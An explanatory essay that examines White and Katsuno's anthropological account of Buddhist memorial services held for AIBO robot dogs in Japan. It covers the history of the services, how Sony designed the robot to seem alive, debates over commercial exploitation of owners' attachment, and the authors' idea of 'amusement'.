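# White and Katsuno on Memorial Services for AIBO Robot Dogs in Japan

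## What happened at the memorial services, and why were they held?

In April 2018 the priest Ōi Bungen held a Buddhist memorial service for more than a hundred robot dogs at Kōfuku-ji, a temple in Isumi, in Chiba Prefecture east of Tokyo. The robots were AIBO, the mechanical pet that Sony sold from 1999 to 2006, and they were about to go to a repair company for parts. This was the sixth such service Ōi had conducted since 2015.

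The anthropologists Daniel White of the University of Cambridge and Hirofumi Katsuno of Doshisha University study how modelling emotion in machines changes the way people express their own. White, who attended the service, described this joint project in Anthropology News. In *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (2021), White and Katsuno argue that people develop a capacity to sense life in a robot by caring for it and playing with it, and that companies design robots to bring this out.

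White and Katsuno's argument depends on two concepts, animacy and affect. Animacy is the quality of seeming alive, whether or not the thing is alive. A curtain that stirs in a dark room can seem alive for a second. Affect is bodily feeling, the capacity to be moved, before anyone has named it as a particular emotion. A guest at the temple might feel a catch in the throat when a small robot starts to chant, and only afterwards decide whether that was grief or delight. White and Katsuno add that affects are never wholly private or raw, because social life has already shaped what a person is ready to feel.

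### How the services began

Sony put AIBO on sale in June 1999, by advance order, at ¥250,000. *AIBOにみる「修理の心得」* (Mohri and Norimatsu, 2025), an article on the ethics of repair, reports that 3,000 units sold in Japan in twenty minutes and 2,000 in the United States in four days. White and Katsuno write that 5,000 sold out in Japan alone in twenty minutes. That figure probably combines the two countries' sales, since National Geographic's *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs* also gives 3,000 for Japan and describes that as the larger share of the first run.

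Sony had aimed the robot at men in their thirties who liked technology and had not expected women in their fifties and older to buy it too. Owners dressed their AIBO in clothes and met friends to watch the robots play, and many came to regard theirs as a family member with its own character. Sony sold about 150,000 in all, according to Satō (2016) in *Remembering AIBO*. The company ended the line in 2006 as its priorities shifted and its finances worsened.

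Sources disagree about when Sony stopped repairing the robots. White and Katsuno say repairs ended in 2006, when production did. Satō writes that Sony kept an AIBO "clinic" open and closed it only because spare parts had run out by 2014, and Mohri and Norimatsu also date the end of support to 2014. The later date is more believable because it comes from people close to the repair work and explains why the memorial services started in 2015 and not eight years earlier. Mohri, who wrote the introduction to the 2025 article, describes the owners' alarm at the time that a pet that was never supposed to die was now going to.

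A-FUN, a repair company, stepped in. Norimatsu Nobuyuki, a former Sony employee, had founded it to fix electronics that their makers no longer serviced, and had staffed it with other Sony veterans. None of them had worked on AIBO. When the first owner asked for help, they had no parts or design plans, and the repair took four months. Word spread, and by the time of Satō's article A-FUN had repaired about 400 AIBOs.

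A-FUN's staff describe their work in medical terms. A repair is "surgery", a robot that goes home has left hospital, and the old machines that supply parts are "organ donors". This language may be partly whimsy and marketing, but a story Norimatsu tells suggests the company also learned it from customers. While repairing an AIBO, his well-meaning technicians once replaced its scratched face. The owner told them that this was not their pet, so A-FUN put the old face back. To the owner, the scratch was part of their years together, and a cleaner copy was no substitute. Norimatsu is not a neutral witness to his clients' devotion, but the story shows how much A-FUN was asking of owners when it asked them to give up an AIBO's body for parts.

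Sony had stopped making components, so A-FUN could get them only from other AIBO. At first it bought the robots at internet auctions. Then people who had heard of the shortage began to donate AIBO that no longer worked, and the staff were reluctant to take apart things that someone had treasured. Norimatsu told Satō that they wanted to show the robots respect and pray for their souls first.

Two accounts of how the company found its priest differ, though both could be true. White and Katsuno write that Norimatsu heard an "interesting Buddhist monk" on local radio and sought him out. Satō writes that Kanbara Ikuhiro, an A-FUN engineer who lived near the temple, proposed the idea to Ōi. Ōi, whose first name Satō gives as Fumihiko, had been a radio enthusiast in his youth and gladly agreed.

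Satō dates the first service to January 2015 and counts 17 robots. Crowe (2015), in *Do All Robot Dogs Go to Heaven?*, wrote a few weeks later that owners had held a funeral for 19. Norimatsu himself dates the first service to January 2014, although Mohri's introduction to the same article says 2015, as do White and Katsuno. Norimatsu may have meant the Japanese fiscal year 2014, which ran from April 2014 to March 2015. Press coverage of the first service brought in more robots, and A-FUN and Ōi began holding another service whenever about a hundred had accumulated.

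### The service of April 2018

The robots stood side by side on a long, three-tiered altar covered in white linen, facing the priest and about fifty people. Each wore a tag with the name of its family and the place it came from. White and Katsuno count 109 robots, while Suzuki (2018) reports 114 in *Fido funeral*, an Agence France-Presse report also carried by Inquirer Lifestyle. The small difference doesn't affect the argument.

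Ōi began by chanting rapidly from the Lotus Sutra, the most revered scripture in Nichiren, his school of Buddhism. The chant was meant to comfort the robots' spirits. He then moved along the row waving a string of prayer beads, which, in the terms of the rite, freed the spirits from their mechanical bodies.

Next he sat down and read an *ekōmon*, a written prayer that passes the merit of a service on to the dead. Priests normally take the words from a sutra, but Ōi had written his own for the second service, in 2015, and included quantum physics and the history of technology. He then thanked the guests and spoke informally about what robots can teach people about life and about Buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment that his tradition finds in all things.

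Palro, a small humanoid robot that Fujisoft makes for conversation with elderly people, recited the closing sutra in a high mechanical voice, with two doglike robots assisting. A-FUN's employees then packed the AIBO into boxes and sent them to the service centre.

White describes a warm, reverent mood and soft smiles on nearly every face. But White and Katsuno also report that A-FUN's employees outnumber the owners at these services, so the smiles are better evidence of how the people who repair AIBO felt than of how the owners felt. Some owners did not attend and were represented only by a robot with a name tag.

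### Why the rite comes before the dismantling

Until the service is over, an AIBO is still somebody's pet, and opening it up to take its motors would be a kind of injury. Afterwards, A-FUN can treat it as a donated body. The company calls this *kentai*, the ordinary Japanese term for leaving one's body to medical science.

The accounts differ on where the soul goes. White and Katsuno write that Ōi releases it from the robot. Satō, explaining such rites in general, says it rises to heaven, so that the owner can part with the object without lingering attachment. Norimatsu, writing in 2025, says the service returns the soul to the owner while A-FUN uses the body, an account that suits a repair firm. In all three versions the soul leaves the robot, so a technician may take the robot apart in good conscience, whatever each guest privately believed about souls.

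Norimatsu's second reason for the services is that many owners are now old and need a way to say goodbye to a companion they have lived with for years. A-FUN finds new homes for donated robots in good condition instead of taking them apart for parts. These robots go to private owners, children's hospitals and homes for the elderly, on the strict condition that nobody resells them.

### Rites for needles and dolls

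Japan had memorial services for objects before the ones for AIBO. They are called *kuyō*, a word that translates a Sanskrit term for bringing offerings. Kretschmer (2000), in *Mortuary Rites for Inanimate Objects*, explains that Buddhists first used the word for worship of the Buddha, his teaching and the monastic community. Japanese speakers now use it chiefly for ancestral rites, but also for rites for pets and stillborn children. People also hold kuyō for combs, clocks, shoes, eyeglasses and semiconductors. Kretschmer finds no proof of kuyō for objects before the Edo period, which began in 1603. Many date only from the second half of the twentieth century, often because a trade association started them. Only people with some special tie to an object hold a kuyō for it.

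The best known is *hari kuyō*, the rite for needles, usually held on 8 February or 8 December. People who sew bring their old needles to a temple or shrine and push them into a block of tofu, so that after a lifetime of hard work the needle's last task is easy. Kretschmer watched the rite in 1996 at Sensō-ji, a large temple in Tokyo. Women stuck their needles into the tofu, lit incense and bowed. About ten priests chanted and scattered artificial leaves, and one gave a short speech thanking the needles. The ceremony took half an hour, and the temple later buried the needles in its grounds.

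Nearly everyone she asked spoke of gratitude, and some also wanted to sew better. Yet many of the needles looked undamaged to her, as if people had brought new ones just to have something to bring. She concludes that people can give thanks out of duty as much as attachment. At Kōfuku-ji, an observer can also infer fairly little from people's attendance at a rite about how strongly they felt.

Dolls are a closer parallel to AIBO, because they have faces and a place in the household. Gygi (2018), in *Things that Believe*, describes a 2012 service at Shōryakuji, a temple in Nara Prefecture, attended by about a hundred people. Monks played court music and recited the Heart Sutra, visitors lit incense in front of the dolls, and the priests then lit a pyre outside. Temples used to burn the dolls, but many are now plastic and give off toxic fumes. At Shōryakuji, the monks instead burned wooden sticks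 on which participants had written their names, while a few representative dolls sat on an altar. A disposal company disposed of the dolls. One woman told Gygi that the service eased her guilt about discarding something that people could still use. In Gygi's reading, such rites give people closure by offering a correct way to part with a thing, without requiring them to say what they believe about it.

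Gygi suspects that some of the dolls end up back on the market but could not confirm it, and the monks would not say. The comfort owners take from the rite depends partly on not knowing what happens to the dolls. At Kōfuku-ji, by contrast, owners donate their AIBO so that A-FUN can use the parts in other AIBO. Such reuse has some precedent. Kretschmer mentions a shrine in Wakayama that purifies plastic dolls and then gives them to children's charities, and kimonos that people have made into bags and tablecloths after the rite.

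Ōi adapted the rite and wrote his own prayer for it. He began with the usual flowers and fruit on the altar and later added pliers, wire clippers and circuit testers, which he thought more fitting offerings for a robot. At the fourth service, in July 2016, AIBO programmed by A-FUN's engineers recited the sutras, which astonished Ōi. "You won't see any other priest doing a ceremony like this one!" he told White and Katsuno. He is surely right about the details, but kuyō for objects have always varied from temple to temple, and the people who make or use an object have often invented a rite for it. A repair firm asking a local priest to honour the machines its business depends on fits that pattern quite well.

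### Did the temple do it for the money?

White and Katsuno cite Kretschmer and the folklorist Matsuzaki Kenzō for the view that the growth of memorial services (kuyō) in the late twentieth century was connected to temples' search for new income as older sources declined. In 2012, Shōryakuji charged ¥5,000 to hold a service for a cardboard box of dolls. Gygi calls doll services an investment that combines financial gain with pastoral care, and does not treat the gain as proof that the care is insincere.

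Kōfuku-ji receives donations from both AIBO owners and A-FUN, as is customary at Buddhist services. Ōi and Norimatsu firmly deny that money drives the ceremony, and Ōi has scolded other researchers for misunderstanding kuyō on this point. White and Katsuno report the denial in a note but give no figures for the donations, so readers have only the word of the two men with the most at stake. There is also little evidence against the temple. It holds little more than one service a year, attended largely by the repair firm's staff, which seems unlikely to earn a priest much. A-FUN's benefit is clearer, because each service makes about a hundred robots available for parts. Norimatsu told White and Katsuno that the ceremonies had helped his company succeed. His denial could still be true, because the company could have profited from the ceremonies even if they weren't started for that purpose.

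### After 2018

About 800 AIBO had been included in the services by the spring of 2018, and Norimatsu counts the thirteenth service in fiscal 2024, which ended in March 2025. Sony released a new aibo in 2018. In June 2026, The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026) reported Sony's announcement that it would stop selling this model in Japan once stocks ran out but would continue repairs. By late November the robots had sold out and production had ended, according to ABC News' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026). Sony now runs an adoption programme that takes robots from owners who have to part with them, repairs them and places them in hospitals, much as A-FUN had been doing with the older dogs.

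## How was the robot dog designed to seem alive, and who gained from the attachment?

White and Katsuno use the Japanese engineering term *seimeikan*, "sense of life", for the impression AIBO's makers wanted to create. The term covers both what an engineer tries to produce and what a user feels. Natural movement, surprise, charm and play all contribute to it.

The engineers chose a pet for practical reasons. A useful household robot has to be safe and reliable. In *エンターテインメントロボットAIBOの開発*, a short technical paper, Fujita, Kageyama and colleagues (2003), who developed AIBO at Sony, explain that they avoided this obstacle by turning to entertainment. Donath (2018), in *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?*, adds that a pet needed neither fluent language nor difficult physical skills, and that missing the ball did no harm.

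White and Katsuno trace the aim to a 1998 English paper about an early prototype, Fujita and Kitano's *Development of an Autonomous Quadruped Robot for Robot Entertainment*. Fujita and Kitano promised that such robots would offer "an unquestionable sense of reality", a phrase that White and Katsuno quote and treat as equivalent to seimeikan, though it probably isn't. Just before it, Fujita and Kitano predict that after the internet gold rush people will want real objects to play with and touch. They seem to have meant the reality of a solid object as opposed to something on a screen, which an object can have without seeming alive.

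White and Katsuno are right that Sony wanted AIBO to seem alive, even if the 1998 quotation doesn't show it. Fujita, Kageyama and colleagues never use the word seimeikan, but they write that they wanted users to feel as if AIBO had instincts and emotions, and so to empathise with it. Arkin, a Georgia Tech roboticist who worked with Sony on AIBO, describes the goal as an "illusion of life" in his article *Moving Up the Food Chain*. Sony used the term seimeikan itself for the 2018 model. White and Katsuno quote Sony's Fujimoto Yoshihide calling it the key to a robot that can join a family, and a design on this theme won a Japanese national invention prize in 2020, according to IT之家's *索尼宣布AI机器狗aibo ERS-1000将在日本停售* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

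### Laws, moods and growing up

In Isaac Asimov's fiction, a robot must not harm humans, must obey them, and must protect its own existence. AIBO's engineers kept the rule against harm but replaced the rules on obedience and self-preservation. AIBO was to "attend to and love its owners", and to listen to their sloppy talk but sometimes say "nasty things" in return. Ignoring its owner, which would be a fault in a vacuum cleaner, makes a pet seem to have a will of its own.

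The early AIBO models didn't speak. The first communicated in musical tones. A later one recognised speech, but the engineers had it answer with sounds that copied the loudness and pitch of the owner's speech, rather than with words, so that owners wouldn't expect it to understand more than it did. Donath sees the same thinking in the body, which the designers left visibly mechanical. People expected little of it, so its lifelike movement impressed them more.

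AIBO's moods came from what Arkin calls the instinct/emotion model. It used six basic emotions from the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that people everywhere recognise the same few emotions in faces: happiness, anger, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust. The engineers placed these six in a space with three dimensions:

- **Pleasantness** was high as long as internal variables such as "hunger" and "thirst" stayed within set limits.
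- **Arousal** followed a daily rhythm and also responded to unexpected events.
- **Confidence** depended on how certain the software was that it had recognised something correctly.

The robot's "emotional state" was a small set of numbers that kept changing with its sensor readings. Arkin concedes that this is relatively simple.

Besides moods, the engineers gave AIBO the ability to learn and grow. It passed through four stages, from infancy to adulthood, as the software updated its sets of behaviours over time. Owners influenced how it developed through reinforcement learning, in which a program comes to favour actions that have been rewarded. The engineers also gave each situation several possible next actions, each with its own probability, so the same pat on the head didn't always get the same response.

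Some of AIBO's liveliness came more from animation than from AI. Sony's staff composed many of its movements by hand with an editing tool, and its walk used no feedback control. Much of its apparent complexity came from the variety of ways it could sit, lie down and get up after a fall.

White and Katsuno say in a note that neither the engineers nor Sony's advertisements identified AIBO as a dog, and that users and the media made the comparison. That may be true of the 1999 launch, but by 2001 Sony's researchers were openly modelling its behaviour on a dog's. *Ethological Modeling and Architecture for an Entertainment Robot* (Fujita, Hasegawa and Takagi, 2001) describes how to implement a model of a domestic dog's behaviour on AIBO.

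### How a number becomes a sulk

Donath writes that when someone held out a hand to an AIBO, it would probably offer a paw, but it might hesitate, ignore the hand or do something else, depending on its recent activity and past experience. The reasons are in the published design, and its steps are easier to follow with some invented numbers.

Suppose an owner comes home late and holds out her hand. AIBO's sensors detect it, and the program can respond in several ways, such as giving a paw or turning away. For weeks she has patted AIBO whenever it gave its paw, which has raised the probability of that action from 40% to 80%. But tonight the "hunger" variable is outside its limits, which lowers pleasantness, and the late hour has lowered arousal. If this state halves the chance of a friendly response, the probability of giving a paw falls back to 40%. The program then makes a random draw, and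 AIBO turns its head away.

Donath reports that the engineers aimed for behavior between pure chance and a fixed rule. Owners would have found no pattern to interpret in purely random behavior, and they would soon have worked out a fixed rule. An owner whose AIBO gave her its paw this morning but won't look at her now might decide it is sulking because she was out all day. She is wrong about the cause, but the change is real, because her AIBO behaves differently late in the day and her own training has changed it. The engineers also adjusted the timing, so that AIBO reacted at once to a loud noise but paused before some other responses, as if thinking.

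Owners of the newer aibo do interpret such behaviour this way. Miyazawa and Yoshie (2026), in *Emotional Engagement and Well-Being in Japanese Households Through Aibo*, interviewed five people who had owned one for over a year. These owners took its sudden wandering and thoughtful-looking pauses as signs of individuality, and felt closer to it as a result. Miyazawa and Yoshie found them through social media communities and personal contacts, so they were probably keener than most owners. The designers also did not control how owners saw the robot. Kubo (2010), in *Technology as Mediation*, found that its appeal to owners became very different from what the engineers had first supposed.

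### Emotional robots before AIBO

English-language histories usually credit Rosalind Picard, an MIT computer scientist, with starting this kind of work. Her 1995 report launched affective computing, the study of computers that deal with emotion. White and Katsuno point to an earlier Japanese project, sponsored by the games company NAMCO, whose members came from environmental science, mental health, animal behaviour and the philosophy of science. Their 1985 report defined an emotional robot as one that satisfies people's emotional desires, reads their emotions and has emotions of its own.

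Picard wanted computers that could recognise emotion, express it and perhaps "have" it. The Japanese team's list also includes recognising and having emotion, but it replaces expression with the satisfaction of human desires. White and Katsuno think this made room for robots that people would find amusing or healing, and would buy. Their reading is fair, and NAMCO's sponsorship makes it more likely, since a games company has good reason to care whether customers are satisfied. But White and Katsuno show only that the idea was around in Japan, and don't trace it from the 1985 report to AIBO's engineers.

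### The death Sony left out

Sony's engineers considered programming AIBO to die but decided that this would be a bad idea for an entertainment robot. Bandai had made the opposite choice with the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped digital pet launched in 1996 that could die if its owner neglected it, and sold 40 million of the first series.

White and Katsuno write that users added death as a fifth stage when their robots broke down. Owners supplied the word "death" and the mourning, but Sony had a larger part in this than that account suggests, because a broken motor was fatal only because Sony had stopped supplying replacements. For *The Lifecycle of Social Robots* (2024), Kamino, Šabanović and Jung interviewed thirteen owners of newer companion robots and staff at three companies, including Norimatsu Emiko, who runs A-FUN with Norimatsu Nobuyuki. She recalled that owners had counted on spare parts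 to keep AIBO going for ever, and that many threw out broken robots before A-FUN began its repairs.

### Did the services bring aibo back?

White and Katsuno describe a loop in which engineers design robots that people want to care for, and this care leads to memorial services when the robots fail. The services attract publicity, from which the maker learns how attached people are, and it builds a new model with this in mind.

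The last claim, that the ceremonies contributed to Sony's decision to bring the robot back in 2018, is the weakest. Early in their article, White and Katsuno attribute this view to Norimatsu Nobuyuki. Later they state in their own voice, without new evidence, that the ceremonies and their publicity "played a pivotal role". Norimatsu had left Sony, and his company benefits if people think the services mattered. White and Katsuno quote two Sony managers on other subjects but cite nobody at Sony on this one.

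There are other explanations. Sony had ended the line when its finances were poor, and Fortune (2017) reported that it unveiled the new aibo one day after forecasting its highest-ever annual profit. The technology had also changed, as White and Katsuno acknowledge, and cloud computing made a different kind of robot possible. The services had been in the news for more than two years by the unveiling, so they could have had some influence. They quite plausibly reminded Sony's managers that AIBO had a loyal public, but calling them "pivotal" goes well beyond the evidence.

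Sony's adoption programme, which began in 2023, is a better example of the loop because Sony itself said that owners' attachment had led it to do something new. Kamino and colleagues report that Sony cited a growing number of enquiries from owners who could no longer keep their aibo. Sony has also taken up the language of care. While an aibo is away for repair, its owner's phone app shows it in hospital with an ice pack on its head.

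### The part of aibo that Sony keeps

The new aibo cost ¥198,000 in Japan and connected to Sony's servers, which store its memories and help develop its personality. Much of what makes it that particular dog is therefore on the company's computers, not in the body the customer owns. Owners can also see a virtual version of it in the app. Kawanishi Izumi, who headed Sony's robotics business, said that aibo's "essence" is on the servers and, perhaps half joking, called what they host its *honzon*, the word for a temple's principal object of worship.

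Buyers of the first American edition of aibo paid $2,899, which included three years of the cloud plan. When Sony announced the end of Japanese sales, it promised to keep the cloud plans and technical support, according to CP24's *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy aibo* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report. Asked about a new generation, Sony said only that "the aibo business will continue". It had not disclosed how many of the 2018 model it had sold, so outsiders can't tell how much it earned from them.

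### Does the maker exploit the attachment?

White and Katsuno warn that companies may turn care against the people who give it, for instance through "privatized modes of affective data collection", meaning that a firm could gather and own records of how people feel and behave around a robot. They don't develop the point or give an example. One use of aibo shows what is possible, although Miyazawa and Yoshie present it as a benefit: some adult children use its photo-sharing function to check casually on elderly parents.

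Donath accepts that people have long felt affection for needles and other tools, but she objects that nobody designed a needle to seem conscious. She argues that seeing a mind in a needle takes imagination, while a person only has to go along with the design of a social robot. She still calls the original AIBO "innocent", because its makers wanted owners to like it and play with it, and had not built it to extract their secrets or sell them anything more. By that test the 2018 aibo is less innocent, because it depends on a paid plan and owners in Miyazawa and Yoshie's study talk of buying it treats. Kamino and colleagues cite the researcher Kate Darling, who asks whether charging people to keep such a robot "alive" is a reasonable use of the market or exploitation.

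White and Katsuno reply that caution about the industry is no reason to think less of the pleasure owners take in their robots. They argue that owners can enjoy a robot thoughtfully, and that a critic who sees only manipulation isn't listening to those owners. The interviews partly support this. One woman told Kamino and colleagues how anxious she was about what would happen to the family's aibo after her death, then laughed and admitted that she switched it on and off whenever it suited her. She doesn't sound deceived. But White and Katsuno are answering the charge that owners are foolish, while Darling's question is about the power a company has when even a clear-headed owner must pay whatever it asks or lose the dog she knows.

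Katsuno and White are more critical of the companies in their later work, *Haptic Creatures* (2022). They report that executives worry about a "three-month barrier", the point at which buyers tend to lose interest. Cloud services help firms get past it because the robot keeps adapting to its owner, who pays a monthly fee. Katsuno and White conclude that the firm makes money from the growth of the relationship itself.

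### Robots that rely on touch

AIBO had a model of emotions, but in *Haptic Creatures*, Katsuno and White describe newer robots that depend more on touch to seem alive. Groove X's LOVOT, a furry robot on wheels, has a body as warm as a newborn baby's. Yukai Engineering's Qoobo, a headless cushion, wags its tail according to how hard and fast someone strokes it.

Katsuno introduced Qoobo to twenty people in a workshop at his university in 2019, and three of them took one home for a week. Hikari, a student who missed her family's cat, was delighted at first. Within days she noticed that Qoobo never got warm on her lap and was "too obedient", since cats rebel. But when its tail brushed her arm unexpectedly, she remembered the cat and felt comforted. Kaori, who had allergies and had never kept a furry pet, ended up living with hers for about three months. She reached for it when she lost at a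 video game. Siri had disappointed her because a wrong answer in words reminded her that it was a program, whereas a wagging tail could hardly be wrong.

Katsuno and White picked these two students because their stories were especially evocative, so we can't tell from them how common such feelings are. The stories still show that a person can take comfort in a robot with no face and no model of emotion, which makes the Ekman part of AIBO's design seem less essential than it does in the 2021 article. Hikari's complaint, however, supports the rewritten laws, because she missed being defied.

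White's fieldwork among LOVOT fans raises the question of exploitation again. In *The Future of LOVOT*, a fan named Aya, who says she has no interest in technology, is immediately moved by the robot and can't explain why. She expects one or two people in ten may eventually settle for relationships with robots like it, and insists that this is their choice.

### What owners lose when support ends

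That choice lasts only as long as the company supports the robot. Kamino and colleagues interviewed owners in 2023, when Sony was still selling aibo, and some were already stocking up on parts. One had bought an aibo because she couldn't face the death of another real dog, and now she feared the end of product support in much the same way. Most of the thirteen owners worried more about dying first and leaving the robot to people who would see it as bulky rubbish. These were committed owners, many in their sixties or seventies, and people who had put their robots away in a cupboard would have answered differently.

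Sharp, which makes the small humanoid RoBoHoN, and Groove X both offer to move a robot's memories into a new body when the old one is beyond repair. A Groove X representative described the life of its robot LOVOT as eternal. One LOVOT owner said he would be grateful for such a transfer after a fire. An aibo owner was uneasy about the idea and doubted that people could cope emotionally with a copy that remembered everything.

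Keeping an aibo's memories can also be painful. One man inherited the aibo that had been with his mother in hospital when she died. Because he looked like her, the robot kept mistaking him for her and coming up to him. He felt it was searching for her, and he and his wife eventually erased its memory. They still play with it at the hour his mother used to, but it now has a different birthday.

A-FUN needs five or six donor robots to restore one older AIBO. A newer aibo could also donate a motor, but not the records on Sony's servers.

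## What do White and Katsuno mean by amusement and a sense of life?

Sony's engineers could make an AIBO turn its head away, but it took an owner to see a sulk in the movement. White and Katsuno's central argument is about how people come to sense life in a robot. It has four steps:

1. Animacy is a capacity that people exercise, and it changes with practice and circumstances. Engineers can't simply build it into a robot, and Japanese people don't simply inherit it as a belief.
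2. Engineers try to bring this capacity out by designing for seimeikan, the "sense of life", and users develop it through play and care.
3. Amusement lets users do this. The word here means a cultivated openness to treating a robot as alive, with some play and enchantment in it. An amused owner knows that the robot is artificial and feels no need to choose between "artificial" and "alive".
4. Scholars who treat the living robot as a contradiction, and try to resolve it, miss the pleasure that keeps people attached to it.

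The idea that people can train themselves to be enchanted comes partly from the political theorist Jane Bennett, whom White and Katsuno cite. They add that companies in the market have their own reasons to train people this way.

### Ōi's prayer

Their main example is the prayer that Ōi wrote for the services and chanted in the style of a sutra. He delivered it so fast that the guests probably took in more of the sound than the argument.

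The prayer starts with the history of technology. Ōi describes how better measuring devices revealed phenomena that had been invisible. He then credits modern robotics to cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's science of control and feedback in machines and living things. He warns that Nobel's dynamite, Curie's radium and Kekulé's benzene ring all looked like benefits at first but in time made people suffer.

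Ōi explains this with two terms from physics. A scalar, such as temperature, has only a size, while a vector, such as wind velocity, also has a direction. Technology, he says, is a scalar, neither right nor wrong. It becomes a vector when people use it, because they can direct it towards good or harm. AIBO only partly fits this description, because its engineers had designed it to win affection, so it already had a direction when it left the factory.

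Ōi then makes the religious claim that all things are connected and that animate and inanimate objects do not differ. They seem separate, he says, only because humans observe so shallowly. The gathering is meant to uncover the feeling of this connection, for which he uses the English word "reliving", meaning rebirth. White and Katsuno suspect that he chose English to make a religious idea sound more scientific.

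At the end, Ōi prays for this feeling to reach AIBO and "the spirit seemingly within the machine". "Seemingly" translates *aru de arō*, which marks a guess, rather like "presumably". It leaves open whether there is a spirit, but suggests one slightly more strongly than the English does. Both wordings let the guests pray for the spirit without first deciding whether it exists, which makes this the clearest case of amusement in the rite.

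White and Katsuno argue that Ōi is inviting people to feel something rather than accept a theory. The chanting and his stated purpose support this reading. But White and Katsuno go beyond what he said when they write that the ceremony should help people reach this understanding "instinctively and unconsciously". In their own translation, people instinctively feel that the age requires them to *think* more deeply about the world. Ōi wanted more thinking as well as more feeling, and elsewhere in the article they acknowledge that he tried to bring the two together.

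### What AIBO taught the priest

A week after the service, Ōi told White, half joking, that thinking was stupid and boring and that he preferred to feel. He had about a dozen books he was reading in front of him, including works on quantum theory and big data.

He called the alternative *jikkan*, written with the characters for "reality" and "feeling". It means understanding something by feeling it rather than by reasoning about it. His Buddhist teachers had taught him that mountains, rivers, grasses and trees all have Buddha-nature, but he said he had never understood this until AIBO made him feel it. He compared it to imagining extra dimensions of space, which he thought nearly impossible through knowledge but possible through *jikkan*.

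White and Katsuno pressed him on what it was about AIBO that had done this. He smiled and answered in English: "Divine mercy."

White and Katsuno conclude that Ōi achieved his openness through interaction and practice rather than having it naturally. His answer doesn't fit this conclusion well, because people receive mercy rather than acquire it by practising. White and Katsuno also never describe him living or playing with an AIBO, so readers have to trust that he practised.

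Ōi said more about play. To explain why he and Norimatsu had started the services, he cited the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga, who argued that play is basic to how people create culture and pass it on. Then he sang part of "Lucy in the Sky with Diamonds". White and Katsuno report that Norimatsu, too, traced his idea to the amusement and unexpected familiarity that owners had found in AIBO. They paraphrase him, so "amusement" may be their word. Elsewhere, Norimatsu has given reasons that sound more solemn: respect for the donated robots and a farewell for ageing owners.

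### "I want to think so"

White and Katsuno also spoke to Matsunaga, a media technology consultant and early adopter of companion robots, and Ukai, a Buddhist priest who had attended an AIBO service. They asked whether things such as robots, cars, guitars and sewing needles have spirit. Ukai said they do. Matsunaga agreed, but later gave this reason: "it's because I want to think so." Matsunaga explained that the strength of that feeling creates a story, which then draws in other people.

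Matsunaga openly acknowledged the part that wishing played and was moved anyway, whereas wishful thinkers usually don't realise that a wish is shaping what they believe. This is better evidence for amusement than most of what Ōi said, because Matsunaga was not a priest and wasn't defending a doctrine.

The other example comes from Kōdaiji, a Zen temple in Kyoto. Its senior monks worked with roboticists at Osaka University to install Mindar, an android of Kannon, a bodhisattva (a figure who helps others towards enlightenment). The head monk, Gotō Tenshō, had first wanted to re-create the historical Buddha with machine learning, but engineers at Google and Microsoft told him this wasn't yet possible. He settled for an android that would help explain the Heart Sutra's teaching on emptiness. He thought that Buddhist statues had always been teaching aids and that nobody had updated them for about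 two thousand years. Members of the project told White and Katsuno, usually with a chuckle, that nothing could teach Buddhism better than a robot with no attachment to its body.

Mindar shows that other clergy enjoy the puzzle of a living machine. It offers little evidence about the bond between owners and their robots, because nobody raised Mindar from infancy or sent it away for repair.

### Is this more than acting "as if"?

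In *Ritual and Its Consequences* (2008), Adam Seligman and his co-authors argue that ritual lets people act "as if" something were so, an older theory that might seem to cover all of this. A parent who pours tea for a child's teddy bear does something similar. Both know they are pretending, and they treat the bear as a toy again when tea is over.

White and Katsuno say that amusement goes further, because it becomes an everyday habit of relating to things and widens the range of what people treat as living. On this view, people go on treating an AIBO as living after the memorial service ends. The distinction is clear enough, but supporting it takes evidence from people's homes, and White and Katsuno worked mainly with priests, engineers and marketers. Some domestic evidence fits both theories. The woman who worried about what would happen to her aibo after her death, yet switched it on and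 off as it suited her, might have had this habit or might have been pretending over a long period that the aibo was alive.

White and Katsuno's strongest suggestion, which they make playfully, is that AIBO could be both artificial and alive "in feeling and in fact". If they mean this as a claim about the robot, their fieldwork doesn't support it, because they studied people and did not examine AIBO for signs of life. They report that even Ōi understood AIBO as a simulation of life.

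Pairing "artificial" with "alive" also obscures the real difficulty. An artificial thing, such as a cell assembled in a laboratory, could be alive without contradiction. "Alive" conflicts with "inanimate", and calling AIBO a *living robot* does not remove that conflict.

The phrase makes more sense as a claim about users. Elsewhere White and Katsuno ask anthropologists to relate to affect as a "social fact". People sense life in AIBO and, as a result, repair it, name it and hold services for it, and this would be true even if AIBO had no inner life.

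Arnold, Gould and colleagues (2021), in *Cybernetic Funeral Systems*, draw a bolder conclusion from the same services. They use postphenomenology, a branch of philosophy about how technology shapes the way people experience the world, to compare three robots used in funerals or funeral demonstrations. CARL, a remote-controlled screen on wheels, lets a distant mourner move around the chapel. Pepper, a humanoid robot, chanted sutras in a monk's robes at a Tokyo funeral trade fair in 2017. AIBO takes the part of the corpse. Arnold and colleagues argue that when robots chant for other robots, humans only observe, and that the rite challenges the belief that humans are a special kind of being.

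That is hard to reconcile with the rite at Kōfuku-ji, which a priest led. A repair firm had arranged it and packed up the robots' bodies afterwards. Arnold and colleagues collected their material at funeral-industry conventions, not from AIBO owners.

An earlier paper by the same group, for the conference panel *The Afterlives of Memorial Materials* (Nansen, Hjorth and colleagues, 2019), is more modest and more convincing. It follows Kretschmer in tracing rites for objects to kinship and concern for things rather than to Buddhist doctrine. It also mentions American soldiers in Iraq who, according to a 2013 report, gave a bomb-disposal robot called Boomer a funeral with a 21-gun salute. The case fits White and Katsuno's view that attachment grows out of dealing with a machine, but the soldiers had worked beside Boomer in danger, so play may be only one of the ways people become attached.

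### Learning to stop asking

In their early conversations, White and Katsuno questioned contradictions, such as when Ōi treated Buddha-nature and the psychological idea of consciousness as the same thing. They frowned, interrupted and steered him back to the topic, while Ōi, Ukai and Gotō laughed. White and Katsuno write that after many hours of talk over about a year, they relaxed and began to enjoy the puzzles instead of trying to solve them.

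They call this approach "affect as method". Researchers let their own feelings be changed by the people they study, and then treat those feelings as a legitimate answer to a theoretical question. A researcher asked whether AIBO is alive or artificial might describe what it is like to enjoy not deciding. Other scholars have tried to decide, and White and Katsuno find many of their explanations partly or wholly convincing. They object only that these explanations had kept them from noticing the pleasure of not deciding.

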